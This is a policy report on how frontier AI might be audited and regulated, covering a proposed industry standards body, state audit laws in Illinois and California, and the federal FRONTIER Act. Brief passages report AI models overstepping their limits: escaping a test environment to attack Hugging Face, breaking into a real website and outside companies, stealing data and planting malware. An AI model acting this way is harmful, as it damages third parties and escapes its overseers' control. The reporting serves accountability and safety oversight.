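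A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. The SEC reviews changes to FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA itself and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. A voluntary body for AI, with no new law behind it, would have much less to work with:

| | FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Developers can stay out or leave |
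| Rules | Bind the whole industry | Bind only companies that accept them |
| Examinations | Examiners can demand records | Examiners see what members have agreed to show |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, and expulsion that ends a broker's business | Fines only if members agree to them; an expelled developer can keep selling its models |
| Government supervision | The SEC | None, unless an agency takes on the job |

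Even FINRA's powers have gaps. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years but had no authority to examine the investment advisory business through which he ran his fraud.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the FINRA comparison popular on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called on the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold the majority and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

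The process would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold is "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The developer gives the body access up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, with federal agencies and the national laboratories helping where national security is involved. It also tests whether AI agents deceive people or try to get round their safeguards.
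4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

At first, a developer could release a model that had failed the tests, because the review would be voluntary and Hassabis proposes no penalty. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Frontier AI has no such pass mark now. But Hassabis doesn't say who would judge the tests reliable or which law would make them compulsory. He says only that formalisation "could quickly follow".

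The body would develop its first tests in consultation with the developers, who could then train their models to do well on them. Hassabis expects the body to write its own secret tests later and to replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter. More fundamentally, the review would start only when a developer plans a release. OpenAI's internal prototype, which did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, would not have been reviewed because it was not meant for release.

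The proposal was popular among the companies it would regulate. Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters, and Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* adds Musk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a stronger agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Two days after Hassabis published, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that he, Altman and Amodei all wanted bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems.

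### How the government stepped back

The White House initially took up the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal based on FINRA, and in mid-August senior officials described the plan to Trump and the main AI companies. Officials also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration.

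Mark Zuckerberg may have contributed to that. He objected to the regulator when Trump telephoned him in the week of 17 August, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. He didn't ask Trump to abandon the plan, but said that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. Zuckerberg had publicly warned that delaying models by even a month would endanger America's lead over China. Hassabis's review could take up to 30 days, so he and Zuckerberg disagreed about the central part of the plan.

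Zuckerberg was more comfortable with the White House accord, which includes no review before release. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. He seems more willing to accept an auditor that Meta chooses than a single body that every frontier model must go through.

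David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, opposed a regulator more openly and compared it to a motor vehicle office where models would queue for inspection. He preferred a voluntary scheme like the American film industry's age ratings, which the studios introduced partly to keep the government from censoring films. A studio may release a film without a rating, but many cinemas won't show it. AI has no obvious equivalent of the cinemas, though cloud companies or large customers could refuse unrated models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run either scheme.

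The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, another Wallstreetcn article, which summarises reporting by The Information. The three companies are therefore planning a self-regulator without the supervision that Hassabis proposed in July.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

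Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

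The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan and may have changed since. In the summary by 李, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before deployment
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set up a system for approving auditors and audit firms.

The last of these comes closest to a certificate. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports that SAFA would set standards for certifying outside auditors. No report describes a certificate for a model or a developer. SAFA would therefore act roughly as an accreditation body does for ordinary certifiers, and a customer could ask whether it had approved a developer's auditor. That would be useful, since frontier AI has no list of approved auditors. But the approval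 would show only that the auditor was competent by SAFA's standards, not what the auditor had found.

The plan also has less separation than ordinary certification, because the companies that need audits would have founded the organisation that writes the standards and approves the auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to test models too. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. The reports don't cover xAI's place in the plan, SAFA's budget or any enforcement powers. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding for his version, and SAFA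 has few other likely sources of money without a government partner.

The working group discussed several possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June. The companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not formally contacted everyone on the list, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

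The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the field well enough to tell a serious audit from a superficial one. But Barnes would be advising on auditors' qualifications while METR did similar work itself, and Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI.

As of 6 December, SAFA was not publicly known to have launched, or to have a charter, a list of members or a chief executive. The plan allowed for a start in early 2027, but the signatories of the White House accord are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, so SAFA will probably come too late to approve the first ones.

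### Musk's suggestion that rivals review each other

Elon Musk has proposed a system that needs no new organisation. In an interview with The Economist in July, he suggested that the leading developers talk every few weeks and give one another a week or two of access to new models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that Musk wanted the government to act only if someone had flagged a security problem and the developer was not working to fix it. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready.

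Musk extended the idea at a conference in September. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a "test harness", a common set of safety tests that companies would run on one another's models. Musk wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese developers to take part. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that he thought they could start without waiting for a new regulator.

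The companies could begin quickly because they already have the testers and the computers. Shared tests would also make it harder for a rival to make up a safety concern, because the developer could run the same tests and compare the scores. But a competitor would still gain from delaying a launch, and it would learn a good deal about an unreleased model by having it for two weeks. Frontier Model Forum members exchange information on threats but don't show one another unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't do so either when they tested each other's models in 2025.

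Including Chinese companies would be harder still. The US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June, so it seems very unlikely to let Chinese competitors test new American models before Americans can use them.

xAI's own position on SAFA is unclear. Musk endorsed Hassabis's proposal in July and then suggested peer review, and in August Sacks described him as a supporter of film-style ratings, on which Musk did not comment. xAI also stands outside the Frontier Model Forum. None of this commits it to joining SAFA or accepting its standards.

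### Who would control the standards

In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* set out the main design problems. Three policy experts wrote it, including Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi, former chief AI adviser at NIST. They consider a FINRA-style body under government supervision a reasonable choice, but worry about industry funding. They compare such funding to the credit rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated their investments.

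FINRA addresses this by giving public representatives more board seats than industry. The three authors warn that this may not be enough, because the representatives' interests can change over time. They would instead let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but allow only neutral sources to fund defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. SAFA, as reported, would involve the companies much more closely in defining those terms.

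If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic control SAFA, its standards could be too weak, which would suit all three, or strict in ways that hurt their competitors. For example, SAFA could require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. The three companies could comply for models on their own servers, but a developer that lets people download its weights could not. The rule might be sensible and still remove a competitor, so it matters who votes on it. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will make it hard for open-source developers to help write the standards.

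### Antitrust law

American antitrust law makes companies wary of meeting their competitors to decide what may be sold. Standards bodies are generally legal, but their members can still be sued. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from an antitrust suit over the vote.

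Companies can probably agree on how to measure a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses without breaking antitrust law, because each remains free to compete. Agreeing to slow development is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy. Hassabis wanted the standards body he proposed to be able to coordinate such a slowdown. SEC supervision can protect brokers from antitrust claims over rules that the agency oversees. SAFA would have no such protection without a government partner, so its members' lawyers may limit it to technical questions.

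### Legal authority

No private organisation can forbid a company to release a model just because it failed a test. SAFA could put penalties into a membership contract, but a developer could avoid them by not joining. SAFA would have more influence if large customers, insurers or government buyers required its standards, as some customers now require an ISO certificate.

Congress could make the tests compulsory, but it would probably have to put a government agency above SAFA. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought a private organisation probably could not hold such power without government review. SAFA would face the same objection if it could keep a model off the American market.

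A related problem is that developers now grant access to their models at their own discretion, as the Council on Foreign Relations paper points out. If SAFA tested models on those terms, it would depend on the developers' goodwill as much as CAISI does.

### Staffing and security

SAFA would need people who can test the most capable models, and most such people already work for the developers, the government institutes or a few nonprofits. Industry money would let it pay well, but if it hired mainly from METR and CAISI, the country would have few additional testers.

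The staff would also be a target for spies, because they would have early access to models from every leading developer. Some of their findings might be military secrets, which FINRA's examiners never have to handle. If SAFA kept too much secret, the public would learn little from its work. Foreign governments already have reason to distrust an American body paid for by American companies.

The alternative is for the government to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a separate plan for compulsory CAISI tests, notes that there are only about five frontier developers. It suggests that government assessments could therefore be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. But under that plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the tests would achieve little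 unless CAISI had enough staff to finish them on time.

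## Where the law requires outside audits

Few laws so far require outside audits, though a law can bind even developers that stay out of industry standards bodies. As of 6 December 2026, no American law in force required frontier developers to have an outsider audit how they handle catastrophic risks. Illinois will start requiring such audits in 2028. The European Union already expects outside testing of the most capable models, but through a voluntary code that allows exceptions.

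| Measure | Status | Must a developer use an outsider? | Highest fine for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | Signatories must, with two exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act behind it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
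| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, applies from January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No, they regulate the auditors | – |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | No, it orders a study | – |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, not law | Yes, if Congress passes it | $1 million per violation per day for skipping an audit |

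### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The threshold in the American laws is ten times as high.

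The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) requires the developer to give a model's evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power (Appendix 3.4). It also requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators on similar terms (Appendix 3.5). The developer may not store or analyse the external evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

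*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises two cases in which a signatory can skip the outside evaluators. One is when the developer can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance is already established, judged partly by comparable benchmark performance. This makes sense for a minor update, but a developer could release a series of small updates, each similar to the last, and end up with a rather different model that no outsider had tested.

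The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the field has only a few hundred specialists, a developer could often make this claim honestly.

Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, along with any reports from external evaluators or an explanation of why there were none. The regulator should therefore know which developers used an exception. The public gets at most a summary, so European readers still depend on system cards.

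OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the Commission's list of signatories, which AI for Less Suffering quotes. That chapter includes the provisions on outside evaluators. xAI objected to the rest of the code, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way, and the Act itself doesn't require outside evaluators.

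Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office could enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. On that timetable, it has had these powers over new models for four months, and it is not publicly known to have fined a frontier developer.

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

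The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so xAI's total includes revenue from SpaceX's other businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly qualify too.

**What the auditor checks.** From 2028 each of these companies must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must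 also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

The auditor then judges whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model's ability to help with biological weapons and not to release any that scores above 80% on a certain test. The auditor can check that the company ran the test and respected the limit, but doesn't have to say whether 80% was a sensible limit. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the same weakness, but the audit adds a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority.

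The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. The auditor needs demonstrated competence and experience of working with specialists in frontier safety, but doesn't need a licence. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have.

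**Access.** The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The law gives the auditor no explicit right to interview staff or test a model.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify its redactions. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the report, but the law entitles them only to the redacted version. If a developer removed the main evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment, state officials might know no more than the public.

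The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the law. A first fine may be less than the price of a thorough audit, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. But a developer that refused an audit would also have to explain the refusal to its customers.

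The Illinois rule is firmer than the White House accord in one important respect. A company can keep its promise under the accord by signing a contract with an auditor, whereas Illinois can fine a company if nobody performs the audit. But the Illinois law sets no deadline for finishing the audit report, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

From January 2027, large developers must register with the state, which will publish a list of them. A developer not on the list is either below the thresholds or subject to a penalty of $1,000 a day.

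### What California and New York leave unaudited

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of one template. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and issue a report with each new frontier model. That report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but a developer can comply by stating that none did.

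The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers' claims are therefore a little more credible than before. But nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it followed its framework, and a mistaken claim made in good faith isn't a violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's decision to let companies design their own safeguards while making them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be wrong. The report accepts that the state still has to build its capacity to evaluate AI systems. Without that capacity, the law relies mostly on trusting the companies. Since working on the report, one of its contributors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has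 joined OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, follows the same approach. It applies from 1 January 2027 and requires no audit either.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo outside child-safety audits. This could affect xAI, whose Grok app has offered animated companions. Passing such an audit would give some evidence of how a company protects children, but none of how it handles risks from cyberattacks or weapons.

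### Who may call themselves an auditor

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are state-recognised private auditors of AI developers. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

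The agency must consider whether an applicant has the technical staff to assess AI risks, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. It must report each year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the developers will have some say in who is fit to audit them.

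Under SB 813, no developer has to hire an IVO. A developer might still want to, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from its model. The agency must state on its website that the criteria don't amount to state endorsement of any AI system, so an IVO's audit doesn't make a model "California-approved."

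The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the law includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for both California bills, and its article compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms. That comparison is optimistic for now, because accountants follow detailed common standards and California has only begun to write its own. Like most California laws signed in 2026, AB 1405 takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless it sets a later date for the register.

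Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent verification organizations and to recommend a bill. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider such a bill in early 2027.

Illinois begins to require audits on 1 January 2028, the same day that California's criteria for IVOs are due. The first Illinois auditors will therefore probably start work before any state has designated an IVO, and developers will have to judge for themselves which auditors are competent. Their choices in the first year will be worth examining, because a developer that wants an easy audit will have the most freedom then.

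### The federal FRONTIER Act

The sponsor of SB 813 said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, in the press release Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Congress does have a detailed proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains two kinds of outside check:

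| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who does it | Any competent auditor without a financial interest in the company | An organisation with a federal licence |
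| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Deadline for hiring the first one | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the government first licenses an IVO that has capacity |

Both apply only to developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold. The largest of these developers would need both, and would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (through SpaceX).

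The IVO would have to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike anything in the Illinois law, this is a test that a developer could fail even if it followed its own rules perfectly. But the test is hard to apply. One IVO might accept a small chance that a model helps terrorists because it speeds up medical research, while another might not. Each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and an under secretary of commerce would have to approve them before granting the licence.

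An assessment would run roughly like this:

1. The IVO gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If the developer restricts it in any important way, the IVO must say so in its report. Risks from internal use are in scope.
2. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough.
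4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can challenge redactions as too broad, and can ask to see the full version.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend the model, even if only the company's staff used it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a right to a hearing and to go to court. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no other federal power could restrict a model on these grounds. The suspension power would be a substantial change, because the June 2026 executive order disclaims any licensing power. It would also tie a bad audit result to a power to stop the model, which no certificate or voluntary evaluation does today.

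The bill's protection for auditors is more questionable. If a catastrophe followed an IVO's careless assessment, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a nonprofit the size of METR could hardly risk assessing a frontier model, since one lawsuit could destroy it. But fear of lawsuits helps keep accountants careful. Under the bill, an IVO would mainly worry about losing its licence, which could happen if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

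The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In their summary, the sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws they are targeting. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement, and developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to hire an auditor for the smaller federal audit. If it became law in mid-2027, they could wait until mid-2028, about six months after the Illinois requirement is due to start. In return, the federal rules would apply nationwide and subject the largest companies to deeper scrutiny.

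### Where the bills stand in Congress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee vote and wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

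On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory safety reviews, by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. The bill was not voted down and could come back, but Lau and colleagues count it as one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped that month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that negotiations between the parties were also stuck on 29 September.

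### What the developers asked for

An older California bill, SB 1047, offers the best comparison of the developers' attitudes to compulsory audits. It would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. OpenAI and Meta opposed it in 2024. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it. The bill would also have created legal liability for catastrophic harm, so none of the four positions was about audits alone.

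An early version of the successor bill, SB 53, required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. Anthropic endorsed the bill after that change. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta set up a political fund in California to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. In New York, a fund financed partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act, while Anthropic gave money to a group on the other side.

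OpenAI has since moved towards audits. At a meeting with lawmakers on 15 September 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. This is a notable change from 2024, although the bill would also replace several state rules with a single national one, which OpenAI has long wanted. Because OpenAI has backed only parts of the bill, it could still oppose others, such as the power to suspend a model.

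Anthropic, xAI and Meta are not publicly known to have endorsed the bill's audit provisions. Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further than a yearly audit by embedding evaluators in each developer. Musk has preferred peer review between rivals, and Zuckerberg has so far accepted only an auditor that Meta chooses, under an accord that carries no fine.

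## Why developers limit outside assessment

Developers that support outside audits still restrict what the auditors may see. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to do so too and to give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

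OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. The assessors can get unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with staff, but only as far as each evaluation requires. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits.

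Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo got the right to explain publicly how these conditions limited its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. By 4 December, Apollo had used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

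Developers have publicly given some of the reasons for limits like these. Others are inferences about their motives.

### Security and trade secrets

Anthropic writes that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Private access also carries risks, because a thief who can't break into the developer could try an outside tester instead. The tester may have a version of a model without its safeguards, and notes on how to defeat the public version's safeguards.

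METR (2026) has reported two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive either time, and it now spends more on security.

Testers' mistakes have done more harm. Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for developers, investigated a case in which a misconfigured test gave OpenAI's models access to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and OpenAI reports that a model broke into the real site and used login details it found. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor made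 a similar mistake. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. They were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring, and Anthropic now plans tighter control over outside test environments, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

These cases justify strict conditions for outsiders, but developers have made the same kind of mistake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment that OpenAI ran itself. Developers can also give outsiders access without handing anything over. METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment in Anthropic's offices, and OpenAI provides its assessors with a secure environment on site. For the pilot study in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning text. xAI did not take part.

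Trade secrets are a good reason to redact some material. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) examined all five of Anthropic's redactions and concluded that disclosure would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic had labelled four of the five as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property.

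Redactions are harder to defend when they remove the main evidence, as in METR's November assessment. White refused to give British MPs the full version, calling the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne replied that this reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety. That is a critic's inference, and Anthropic hasn't described its motive that way.

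### Delay to releases

Mark Zuckerberg's warning about America's lead over China is the bluntest version of the argument that outside assessment would delay developers. Delay also matters commercially, because a developer may lead its rivals for only a few weeks. Amodei has drawn a comparison with aircraft inspections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The American regulator typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, which suggests how long the delay could be.

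Outside assessments of AI have been far shorter. The longest in the table are the new pilots at OpenAI, including the six-week one that Transluce describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessment | Time | Tied to a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 week before release | Yes |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from first access to final report | Yes |
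| METR, AI agents inside four developers | 4 weeks | No |
| Transluce, OpenAI's internal alignment tests | 6 weeks planned | No |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI's training and internal use | 4 months planned | No |

The tests before release were short partly because the developers allowed no more time. Their length is evidence of how long developers will delay a release, and a thorough test may take longer.

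Starting outside assessment earlier could help avoid launch delays. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends heavily on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can examine at any time. Assessors who work alongside the developer during training have less to do when the model is ready. This takes staff time, but it needn't delay the launch unless they find something serious.

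OpenAI also wants a delay between a finding and its publication, which is one of the seven principles it published for outside assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The cybersecurity industry accepts such delays because a published flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one. That may be too long for AI. SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.6 card in August and released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, so a report on Grok 4.6 that waited 90 days would have described a superseded model.

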